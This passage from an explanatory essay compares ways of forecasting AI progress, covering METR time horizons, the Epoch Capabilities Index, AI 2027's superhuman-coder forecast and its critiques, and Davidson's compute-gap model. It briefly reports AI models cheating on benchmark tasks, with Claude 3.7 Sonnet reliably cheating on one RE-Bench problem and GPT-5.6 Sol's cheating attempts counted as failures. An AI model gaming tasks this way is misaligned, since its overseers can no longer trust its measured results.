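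The harder step is converting a future ability back into a task length. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the curve relating difficulty to task length should stay straight beyond that. Of the 3.8 doublings between Claude Opus 4.6 and month-long tasks, 2.5 lie past 30 hours. The June 2027 date assumes a straight curve and one doubling every 130.8 days. If difficulty rises half as fast with task length past 30 hours, the date becomes January 2027, and if it rises twice as fast, May 2028.

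Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the observed exponential growth. Their models contain no release dates, so their assumptions could not have produced a trend over time. *How to game the METR plot* is more sceptical, arguing that the logistic fit almost guarantees a straight line on a logarithmic scale whenever a new model solves a few more tasks. This is partly right. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that horizons calculated from overall success rates alone are usually within 25% of those from the full method, so the logarithm of the horizon is largely a rescaled test score. But rescaling cannot make scores improve at a steady pace, and the horizon would have stopped growing if models had stopped solving more tasks in 2023.

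### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has a scale that doesn't use human time. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the original method, which models the score of a model on a benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

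Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is a slope that measures how sharply the benchmark separates models. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still go on one scale if other models were tested on both. Ho and colleagues estimated all the values together from 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

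The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as the current index does, makes no difference to a forecast date. Epoch AI says that, in theory, ten points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Under the formula, ten-point gains are equal only in that they change the log-odds of success on a given benchmark by the same amount. Ten points multiply the odds of success by 2.2 on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and by about 8 on ARC-AGI, which has a steep one. Going from 140 to 150 raises the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

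This equality results from choosing a logistic curve. A different S-shaped curve could put the same models in the same order with different distances between them. The scale also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though every model's answers would stay the same.

To give the index a more concrete meaning, Ho and colleagues related it to METR's horizons. They fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the models that appear in both datasets and testing it on the rest. On the paper's original scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, the line is

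horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

with an R² of 0.85. It gives 4 minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5, which METR's original suite put at 2 hours 17 minutes. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* does the same with Anthropic's own version of the index and predicts a horizon of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7. METR had published no horizon for that model by September 2026, and 18.8 hours is in the range where METR considers its own measurements unreliable.

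The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Ho and colleagues extrapolate that it will reach about 4.4 units in October 2028, which they translate into a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

They don't say how many hours are in a week. A score of 4.4 gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks around the clock or 48 weeks of 40 hours. The around-the-clock figure is closer to 17, and rounding could explain the difference, since a score of 4.5 gives 17 weeks around the clock. If so, "17 weeks" means about 2,900 hours, well over a working year. Reading it as 17 ordinary working weeks gives 680 hours, which is 2.1 doublings less. At the four months per doubling that the formula implies, that is an error of more than eight months.

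The 1,900 hours are close to the 2,000 hours that the middle rate from METR's data gives for September 2028. This agreement isn't independent support, because Ho and colleagues calibrated their formula on METR's horizons.

They also tested their method by extrapolating from data up to September 2024, which slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They deliberately chose a date just before the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem in writing before answering), and call it "in some sense maximally pessimistic". A small error under those conditions is encouraging, but the test covers only one year, while the 2028 forecast covers three.

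The fit window also matters here. Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace and found one in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The table extends each slope three years from GPT-5's score of 2.65.

| Growth per year | Score after three years | Implied horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.352 (before April 2024) | 3.71 | 150 hours |
| 0.55 (whole trend) | 4.30 | 1,300 hours |
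| 0.689 (after April 2024) | 4.72 | 6,200 hours |

The steepest slope gives a time horizon 42 times as long as the shallowest. For February 2026, half a year after GPT-5, the three slopes imply horizons of 6, 8 and 11 hours. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 fits the steepest slope best, but its wide 95% interval includes all three values.

Whether the pace really changed in 2024 is a separate question. The method Ho and colleagues used to detect acceleration reported it 38% of the time on average in simulations that had none. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared several curves by how well they predicted data left out of the fit, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, including the index and METR's horizons. Those two measures track each other closely, so their results are not independent evidence.

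### An S-curve through the same horizons

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's record fits a plateau at least as well as it fits exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid, a curve that starts out exponential, is steepest at an inflection point and then levels off, to 15 leading models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, so the steepest growth was already over. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, which means the sigmoid typically missed a model's horizon by 5 minutes and the exponential by 18.

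The comparison favours the sigmoid in two ways. The sigmoid has three parameters and the exponential has two, and both curves are scored on the data used to fit them. Ge, Bastani and Bastani also fitted and scored their curves in minutes, whereas METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. Measured in minutes, predicting 150 for a model that reached 160 is a larger error than predicting 8 for a model that reached 4. The last few models therefore determine the fit, and the five years of earlier growth barely affect it. Ge, Bastani and Bastani acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and present their curve as a plausible alternative, not a forecast.

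Even so, the sigmoid implies a ceiling that we can check against newer models. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after that point, had a horizon of 137 minutes on the task suite used for the fit. With a mean squared error of 27 over 15 models, the curve can't have missed any of them by more than 20 minutes, so it was below 157 minutes when GPT-5 came out and lower still at the inflection point in June. The ceiling is therefore at most 315 minutes, or five and a quarter hours.

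METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released the month the paper appeared. Part of the difference between that estimate and the ceiling comes from METR's new task suite, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion brings it to about eight hours, still well below 12. GPT-5.6 Sol, released later, had a horizon of 11.3 hours even with every cheating attempt counted as a failure. Both models' 95% intervals extend down to about five hours, so neither estimate is conclusive alone, but if horizons had plateaued at eight hours or less, METR would have to have overestimated both.

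For their longer forecast, Ge, Bastani and Bastani prefer a more elaborate model that multiplies two sigmoids, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. The first passes its inflection point in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. In this model, a new technology can keep overall growth looking exponential while an older one levels off, so continued growth requires further breakthroughs. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, so results from AI models released before then can hardly distinguish the two. Results from later models could, but only on a suite that measures horizons well beyond 16 hours.

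METR has a more general objection to fitting sigmoids. The early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so if the data cover only that part, small changes in them can produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling. For the same reason, such data cannot rule out a ceiling.

### Different kinds of work

In 2025, METR estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks to see whether work outside its own suite follows the same trend. For many, the only public result was an overall score, so METR assumed that success rates fell with task length as steeply as in its own suite. It warns that any single benchmark's result is noisy.

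| Kind of work | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software, competition mathematics, science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | not comparable | about 20 months |

At Tesla's rate, a tenfold improvement takes five and a half years. On practice problems for the AIME, an American mathematics contest, the doubling time was about three months, so a tenfold improvement took about ten months. Both trends fit an exponential, and METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

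Computer use, operating ordinary programs by looking at the screen and clicking, differs from software mainly in its starting point. Its horizon is 50 times shorter, which puts it just under two years behind at four months per doubling. If the rates stay equal, computer use will reach each milestone that much later than software does.

That is a large extrapolation from small tasks. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* gives a median human time of about 112 seconds for tasks in OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks. The OSWorld paper attributes 75% of the failures in its sample to inaccurate mouse clicks. More accurate clicking could therefore raise the score suddenly, and appear as several doublings on METR's chart, without making a system any better at planning a long piece of work.

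For some work, task length isn't a usable scale. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would not fall to 50% until the videos were more than 1,000 minutes long. METR doesn't treat this as a 17-hour horizon. A question about a long video may need no more steps than one about a short video, and a person who can skip through the video doesn't have to watch it all. Price was also a poor measure of difficulty on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, where OpenAI's o1 was not significantly worse at the expensive ones.

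The domain also affects which date a forecaster should care about. METR notes that full automation of AI research, or of the economy, probably depends on the last skills that AI systems acquire. If AI ability at one necessary skill doubles every four months and at another every 20 months, a forecast based on their average will be too early.

### Human skill levels as units

Many forecasts use human performance as the scale, with milestones such as "beginner", "expert" and "better than any human". The research group AI Impacts has compiled histories of how long AI took to get from one milestone to another. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) puts the span from beginner to superhuman at about 49 years. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) found that Go took over 30 years. On ImageNet, a test of recognising what is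 in a photograph, AI went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in three years, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020).

The spans in the table change with the definitions. The first row for each task is the original estimate, and the other rows use different milestones from the same histories.

| Task | Start | End | Years |
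| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Rating of 800, 1957 | Rating above the human record, 2006 | 49 |
| Chess | Rating of over 1000, about 1950 | Rating above the human record, 2006 | 56 |
| Chess | Rating of 800, 1957 | Deep Blue beats Kasparov, 1997 | 40 |
| Go | Better than beginners, by 1987 | AlphaGo, 2017 | over 30 |
| Go | First program, 1968 | AlphaGo, 2017 | 49 |
| ImageNet | Median of five people, 2012 | Better of two trained people, 2015 | 3 |
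| ImageNet | Best of the five, 2013 or 2014 | Better of two trained people, 2015 | 1 to 2 |

The start dates for chess come from two unsourced charts that conflict. One shows a beginner-level machine in 1957, and the other shows a stronger machine about seven years earlier. The end date depends on whether "superhuman" means beating the world champion in a match or having a higher rating. Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, but a short match doesn't show which player is stronger overall. AI Impacts therefore sets the end date at 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902. The highest human rating was 2851 at the time and 2882 by 2020.

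Those ratings use the Elo system, in which a given difference in points means the same expected result at any level. From 1957 to 2006, the best machine's rating rose by an average of 43 points a year. It then rose from 2902 to 3558 by July 2020, or about 47 points a year, so the pace changed little after machines passed the best human. At 43 points a year, defining a beginner as an average player (1500) instead of a novice (800) would shorten the time taken to cross the human range by 16 years, although actual progress was probably less steady.

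In Go, the start of the gap is uncertain because early programs did not play in tournaments and so had no ratings, and nobody knows how well the 1968 program played. The end is more certain, but Grace still has to infer it. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in three games in May 2017, and a version announced that October beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. Grace reasons that if the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version would have won more than half. This assumes that the odds multiply, as they do on an Elo scale, and that the new version's advantage over its predecessor would hold against a human opponent.

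For ImageNet, AI Impacts defined the untrained level by testing five people, who weren't a random sample and had no time limit. Their error rates ranged from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%, counting an answer as right if any of five guesses was. The best AI system had an error rate of 28.2% in 2010 and 15.3% in 2012, so AI had passed the median person by 2012, but not the best of the five. AI Impacts defined the trained level as the better of two annotators, who had an error rate of 5.1%. An AI system beat that in 2015, with 4.5%. Few people practise sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, so nobody knows how well a talented person could do.

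The human range is also much wider in chess than on ImageNet. By the Elo formula, a player rated 800 would score about one point in 160,000 games against a player rated 2882. On ImageNet, the median untrained person was right 81% of the time and the best annotator about 95%. Once AI passes beginners at a new task, the time it takes to pass experts depends on how far apart the two groups are on a scale where progress on that task has been steady.

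## AI 2027 and its successors: defining the automated programmer

AI 2027 is a scenario that AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In the scenario, an AI company builds a "superhuman coder" in March 2027 and uses it to speed up its own research. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a leading company would have such a system in reality.

AI 2027's definition requires that an AI company be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers. On average, each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The agents must be able to work in every field in which the company's researchers are expert. They have to carry out experiments but don't have to choose them.

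No benchmark measures this directly, so Lifland and Jurkovic found two ways to translate the definition into something with a trend.

### Extending the time horizon

The first method starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and estimates the horizon a superhuman coder would need on METR's tasks. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of work, with an 80% range of 16 hours to two years. Lifland's median was ten years, with an 80% range of one month to 1,200 years.

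Lifland thought a time horizon of six months would be enough for an automated programmer if it were measured on real work timed with the best engineers. He raised this to ten years for METR's tasks because they come with better feedback than real work and the people METR timed were slower than a leading company's best staff. That adjustment alone is a factor of 20, or 4.3 doublings.

Both forecasters used a median doubling time of 4.5 months, between METR's long-run figure and its shorter recent one. Lifland gave a 45% probability to a constant doubling time, 45% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, and 10% to each taking 10% more. Jurkovic gave the same three possibilities 50%, 40% and 10%.

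The forecasters then add about four months for making the system cheap and fast enough, subtract about one month because companies have better models than they have released, and assume that AI tools speed up AI research. In Lifland's median case, AI makes work on algorithms 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once the superhuman coder arrives. The simulation advances one day at a time, raises this multiplier as the gap closes, and averages it with a multiplier fixed at 1 for growth in computing power.

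With Lifland's median estimates, the forecast depends heavily on whether the doubling time shrinks. Going from 15 minutes to ten working years (20,000 hours) takes 16.3 doublings, which is 73 months if the doubling time is constant and 37 months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. With the cost and release adjustments, the dates are mid-2031 and mid-2028, respectively. The research speedup brings them forward to September 2028 and January 2027. When the simulation drew every input from its full range, Lifland's median was August 2027, with an 80% range from October 2025 to 2039.

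### The arithmetic of shrinking doublings

Suppose the first doubling takes time d and each later one takes r times as long as the one before. The time for n doublings is

T = d + dr + dr² + … + dr^(n−1)

Multiplying by r and subtracting cancels everything except the first and last terms, leaving T − rT = d − dr^n. Therefore

T = d(1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

If r is below 1, r^n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and T approaches d / (1 − r). The horizon therefore passes every finite target before that time. With AI 2027's values of d = 4.5 months and r = 0.9, the limit is 45 months, or about the end of 2028.

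The table below assumes a 12-hour starting horizon and a first doubling that takes four months. It shows the wait, in months, for each of three targets: one, three and 125 working years.

| r | 2,000 hours | 6,000 hours | 250,000 hours | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (constant) | 29.5 | 35.9 | 57.4 | none |
| 0.95 | 25.2 | 29.5 | 41.7 | 80 |
| 0.9 | 21.6 | 24.4 | 31.2 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 16.1 | 17.3 | 19.2 | 20 |

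Tripling the target from 2,000 to 6,000 hours adds 6.3 months with constant doubling times but only 2.8 months with r at 0.9, because the later doublings are short, with the eighth taking 1.9 months. Changing r from 0.9 to 1 lengthens the wait for the shortest target by 7.9 months and for the longest by 26 months.

This explains why Lifland and Jurkovic got similar dates despite disagreeing so much about the required horizon. Lifland's target was 83 times Jurkovic's. At their median doubling time, reaching the higher target takes 29 months longer if the doubling time stays constant, but only eight months longer if it shrinks with each doubling. A forecaster who is confident that it shrinks can therefore use a rough target, but needs a good estimate of r.

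### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on the second method. It treats each missing ability as a separate gap, instead of raising the required horizon to allow for everything METR's tasks leave out.

The method starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering problems. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven problems, leaving out one that models could solve by luck and one on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated. The median human score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. The top AI system scored about 0.6 when counting the best of several attempts. Lifland and Jurkovic set the starting milestone, "saturation", at 1.5, their estimate of the best human's average score.

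An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores reached a score of 1.5 in 2026. The forecasters then adjusted the date using their own judgment. Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

After saturation, the system must cross seven gaps in order. Each new milestone keeps the requirements of the previous one and adds another. The table gives each gap's median size and 80% range in months of progress at the 2024 pace. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch supplied the last column.

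| Gap | What the system must add | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time horizon | Month-long software projects at 80% success, with clear instructions and tests | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Engineering complexity | Codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Feedback | Vague goals and no tests supplied | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
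| Parallel projects | Several codebases that work together | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Specialization | The actual projects of AI companies | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times faster | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Other | Anything the list has missed | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |

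The medians add up to 43, 33 and 75 months. These totals are rough, since the median of a sum of skewed distributions is higher than the sum of their medians.

The evidence behind most of the gaps is thin. For engineering complexity, Lifland guessed that the larger codebase was equivalent to four times as much code, or two doublings. At three months per doubling, the gap would be six months, but he halved it because nothing else about the task was getting harder.

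To estimate the feedback gap, Jurkovic compared METR's "messier" tasks with its tidier ones. As of February 2025, the best success rate on messy tasks lagged the best on tidy tasks by 15 months for tasks under an hour and by seven months for longer ones. He settled on a gap of three months, partly because he expected a system that could handle month-long projects to have already crossed about half of it. FutureSearch's forecasters estimated the same gap at 18 months.

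Even the first gap has two definitions. The milestone's description refers to tasks that take people about a month, or 160 working hours. But Lifland and Jurkovic entered a range of 8 to 1,000 hours for the required horizon, with a median of 89 hours. That median is 0.8 doublings below 160 hours, a difference of about two and a half months at the three-month doubling time they expected by then.

Lifland's median date from this method was December 2028, Jurkovic's was 2027 and FutureSearch's was 2032. All of them were forecasting the same milestone.

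### Thirty times faster, with thirty times the staff

Lifland and Jurkovic count a task as done only if the AI system is at least as quick and cheap as a person, whereas METR's horizons don't depend on how much the system costs to run. This requirement made little difference in early 2025 because, by their estimate, agents on METR's tasks were about 30 times cheaper than people in the median case, 5 to 10 times cheaper on average, and about five times faster. Because of this advantage, the first method allows four months for cost and speed, while the second, which starts at human cost and speed, allows 6.9 months.

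Both figures depend on how fast prices fall. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50. A 30-fold fall takes 10 months at the median rate and 18 months at a factor of 10 per year. If speed also has to rise 30-fold, and falling prices don't contribute to that, the total improvement needed is 900-fold, which takes about three years at the slower rate.

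In December 2025, Lifland corrected his original estimate of just under seven months. He had reasoned about cost and speed, but the definition specifies speed and number of copies. Making workers faster is more useful than adding proportionally more of them, so he counted a 30-fold speedup as equivalent to 900 times as many workers. Combined with 30 times as many copies, this requires a 27,000-fold increase in labour. Progress on RE-Bench suggested that the increase would take 0.7 years, and Epoch AI's price data suggested 1.9 years.

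Ord has since argued that the cost of AI agents is rising exponentially and that some models now cost nearly as much per hour as a person. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, has reported a contrary finding. If costs are rising faster than wages, the longest tasks an agent can do at human cost are shorter than its METR horizon suggests. An agent that reaches a milestone at ten times a person's cost would meet the cost requirement a year later if prices fall tenfold a year, or seven months later if they fall 50-fold a year.

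### The 15-nanosecond test

A computational physicist examined the forecast and its code in June 2025, writing as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. Much of the criticism concerns the shrinking doublings. Solving the formula for the number of doublings after time t gives

n = ln(1 − (1 − r)t/d) / ln r

and the horizon is the starting horizon times 2^n. Beyond the limit d / (1 − r), the expression inside the first logarithm is negative. For 2030, titotal's calculation gave a horizon with an imaginary part. The curve could still be a fair approximation before the limit, as titotal acknowledges, but the limit doesn't depend on the starting horizon or on the target.

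A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The change adds 35.8 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a constant 4.5 months each. With r at 0.9 and Lifland's ten-year target, they add only eight months, because the extra doublings come at the end of the series, where doubling times fall from about 25 days to less than a day. The median moved much further than the most likely date because doubling times did not shrink in more than half of the simulated runs.

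AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that nobody should change the starting horizon without also changing the doubling time. If doublings get easier as horizons get longer, a system with a much shorter horizon should have a much longer doubling time. Under this rule, the first doubling from a 15-nanosecond horizon would take 16 years, and reaching 15 minutes would take 159 years.

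The reply addresses the starting horizon, and the new rule makes a large difference even for ordinary errors in that estimate. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was 7.5 minutes, the extra doubling adds five months under the new rule, compared with less than one month under the old procedure. But the date is no more sensitive to the target than before, because the target still lies among the short doublings at the end.

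The choice of r therefore needs a good justification, but titotal found little in the original forecast. One argument was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. As titotal pointed out, this would make past growth look faster than it was, and Lifland withdrew the argument.

AI Futures Project's main argument for faster-than-exponential growth in horizons is now that a sufficiently capable system would have an infinite horizon. Task length is measured in human working time, so a system that succeeds at least 80% of the time on every task people can do has no finite 80% horizon. Horizons can reach infinity in finite time only if they grow faster than exponentially at some point. The group accepts that the horizon could stay finite if success falls below 80% on extremely long tasks, but considers this less likely.

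Even if the argument is right, it doesn't establish when doublings begin to shrink or how quickly. Lifland tried to estimate r from his own coding experience. He got about 0.93 by comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks, and about 0.7 by comparing the step from one to four weeks with the step from one to four years. He calls this weak evidence, and the two values lead to very different dates.

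METR's data can't settle the matter either. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to the same time horizons, and they fit almost equally well. By 2030, one curve had reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

The second method had a similar problem with its starting milestone. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that RE-Bench scores would level off near 2.0 and said that the exact ceiling made little difference. They had tried ceilings from about 1.75 to 2.25, all above the 1.5 needed for saturation. As titotal notes, the curve would never reach saturation with a ceiling of 1.4. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, scores were already close to the fitted ceiling. The simulation, however, used the forecasters' own date ranges, not the fitted curve.

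The most consequential mistake was in the research speedup. When titotal ran the calculation back to 2022, it gave a speed multiplier of about 0.6, which would mean that AI tools were slowing research down. Lifland had meant to interpolate the amount by which the multiplier exceeded 1, but the code interpolated the whole multiplier. As a result, the code had work on algorithms going 3.06 times as fast at the halfway point to the superhuman coder, instead of the 1.87 he intended. Fixing this moves the median of the time-horizon method nine months later.

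Other corrections came from Peter Johnson, another critic, and from Lifland himself. The largest allowed for diminishing returns to research and added 13 months. None of the changes altered the definition of the milestone, but together they moved Lifland's median for the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

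### From superhuman coder to automated coder

In December 2025, the group replaced both methods with the AI Futures Model and changed its main milestone to the *automated coder*, an AI system that can replace an AI company's entire coding staff. More precisely, using 5% of the company's computing power, such systems must be as productive without human coders as the human coders would be without AI. This milestone should come earlier than a superhuman coder because it drops the requirement for 30 times the speed and 30 times the staff. Human coders may still be useful when it arrives, as long as the company would lose more by giving up the AI systems than by giving up the coders.

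The model uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute (training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) it takes to train an automated coder. It then forecasts computing power, the number of researchers and algorithmic progress to estimate when a company will have that much.

To compare the models on the same milestone, the group also used the new model to forecast the old one. With Lifland's median inputs and shrinking doubling times in both models, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five years came from the new model's smaller research speedup before coding is fully automated. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about one year, and modelling the computing power that experiments need added about another. Updated estimates of the inputs, mostly those for horizon growth, added the remaining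 year.

With Kokotajlo's inputs, the model's median for an automated coder was 2029. Keeping the doubling time constant moved the median to 2034, and keeping it constant at the faster recent rate of about four months gave 2030, so his forecast depended heavily on both r and the starting doubling time. Kwa has said that changing r alone can move the forecast anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data on its value. He also questioned the required horizons of three years and 125 years. Both seemed to him far longer than a company would need before coding stopped being the main constraint on its research.

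Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April. He also cut his required horizon from three years to one, which removes 1.6 doublings. At a constant four months per doubling, that accounts for about six months, or roughly a third of the shift. If each doubling is shorter than the last, it accounts for less, such as 2.8 months when r is 0.9 in the table above. Other inputs changed too, and the first reason the update lists is a switch to METR's January task suite.

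In August 2026, AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them, citing better modelling and evidence. The update's subtitle, "Uplift and Revenue", refers to two alternatives to task length as a measure of progress. Uplift is how much AI speeds up people's work. Kokotajlo had written in December that he would rather extrapolate coding uplift than time horizons if there were enough data, because uplift is closer to what the forecast is about.

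A further update from AI Futures Project, dated 10 November 2026, has the subtitle "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, is a later milestone than an automated coder, so the subtitle's 2027 date isn't directly comparable with Kokotajlo's mid-2028.

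## Gaps measured in computing power or years of research

METR's tasks stop far short of an intelligence explosion, so forecasters need another scale to predict when one might happen. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson asked how long AI would take to go from being able to do a fifth of people's mental work to being able to do all of it. He measured the distance between those two points in computing power.

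His unit is effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so an algorithm that gets the same result from half the computation doubles effective compute.

The starting milestone is AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and the target is AI that could readily automate all of them. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. "Automate" also requires enough computing power to run enough copies of the AI to replace everyone doing the task. This condition usually changes his results by less than a year.

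Davidson's best guess is that training the target system takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the starting system, a gap of four orders of magnitude. He considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. In his main scenario, using 2020 algorithms, training the starting system takes 10^32 arithmetic operations and training the target system takes 10^36.

The effective compute of the largest training run is a product:

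algorithmic efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Its growth rate in log points is therefore the sum of the three growth rates. In the full version, *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson calculates the time to cross a gap of six orders of magnitude with growth rates of 40%, 40% and 30%. These are continuous rates, so they add up to 110%, and the gap takes ln(10^6) / 1.10 = 12.6 years to cross. Someone who took them for annual percentages would multiply 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.3, get growth by a factor of 2.55 a year, and forecast 14.8 years.

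In his actual forecast, Davidson expects investment to surge once companies and governments see what AI is worth. Effective compute then grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, slowing to 0.4 when a single training run can't take a larger share of the world's AI chips. The average is about 0.5, so four orders of magnitude take eight years. Cotra's earlier forecast, which Davidson built on, uses slower growth rates, and at those rates the same gap takes 11 to 15 years.

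The summary has a unit error in the growth of that share of chips, which it gives as both threefold a year and 72%. On the continuous scale that Davidson uses, threefold is 110% and 72% is only a doubling. The speed of 0.7 matches the 72%. The discrepancy doesn't matter for a gap of four orders of magnitude, because the share reaches its cap either way. For a gap of two orders of magnitude, threefold growth would shorten the wait from 2.9 years to 2.5.

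None of this yet includes AI's own contribution to research. Without automation, Davidson's full simulation raises the best guess to 12 years, because it includes more obstacles to investment. Adding automation cuts it to five. When he draws the inputs from ranges, the median falls to 2.9 years, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 12.5. Part of this last drop comes from his judgment that AI in 2023 could not automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. He discards draws that imply otherwise, which lowers the median gap in computing power from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3.

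### Where the four orders of magnitude come from

Nobody has measured this gap, and the evidence in *Takeoff speeds report* also depends on the choice of endpoints. Doubling AlphaGo's training computation added roughly 300 to 700 Elo points. An intermediate amateur is about 2,800 points below the best player in the world, so crossing that range takes 4 to 9 doublings, or one to three orders of magnitude. Davidson notes that the milestone concerns paid work, which suggests starting just below professional level instead, halving the distance.

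Brain size gives a similar result. In people, a 10% larger brain goes with about 4.5 more IQ points. If that relationship held over a much wider range, a brain ten times larger would mean about 110 more points. Training an AI model ten times larger takes about 100 times the computation, so going from an IQ of 45 to one of 155 would take two orders of magnitude more computation, and going from 70 to 125 would take one.

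Both comparisons probably underestimate the gap, because AI is much better at some tasks than at others. Even a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head. Extrapolations of GPT models' test scores put the easiest and hardest benchmarks four to five orders of magnitude apart, and paid work is more varied than benchmarks. But companies may find it hard to hand over only part of a job to AI. AI would then do little of the economy's work until it could do almost all of it, and the gap would be small.

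The estimate also depends on how hard the target is to reach. If 10^30 operations were enough, Davidson would put the gap at two to three orders of magnitude, because the start of the gap must lie between the AI of the time and the target. If the target required 10^38 operations or more, he would put the gap at five or six orders of magnitude.

### Starting at 5%, 20% or 50%

Davidson calls the choice of 20% "fairly arbitrary". He thinks 5% is too low because a few isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, could reach it. By 50%, AI might already be transforming the economy. He estimates that at 20%, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, since people earn about half of the $100 trillion total.

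The effect of this choice depends on how the share of tasks rises between the known points. Davidson's main scenario fixes two of them, 20% at 10^32 operations and 100% at 10^36. For illustration, suppose the share rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, so that each order of magnitude adds 20 percentage points. One could equally assume that each order of magnitude multiplies the share by about 1.5.

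The table gives the gap in orders of magnitude under each assumption and the years needed to cross it at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. The years in brackets allow for AI speeding up research. They use a toy model from one of Davidson's footnotes, in which progress is twice as fast when people do half the tasks and four times as fast when they do a quarter.

| Start | Gap, line through the share | Years | Gap, line through its logarithm | Years |
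| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 4.75 | 9.5 (4.5) | 7.4 | 14.9 (10.2) |
| 20% | 4 | 8 (3.2) | 4 | 8 (4.0) |
| 50% | 2.5 | 5 (1.3) | 1.7 | 3.4 (1.0) |

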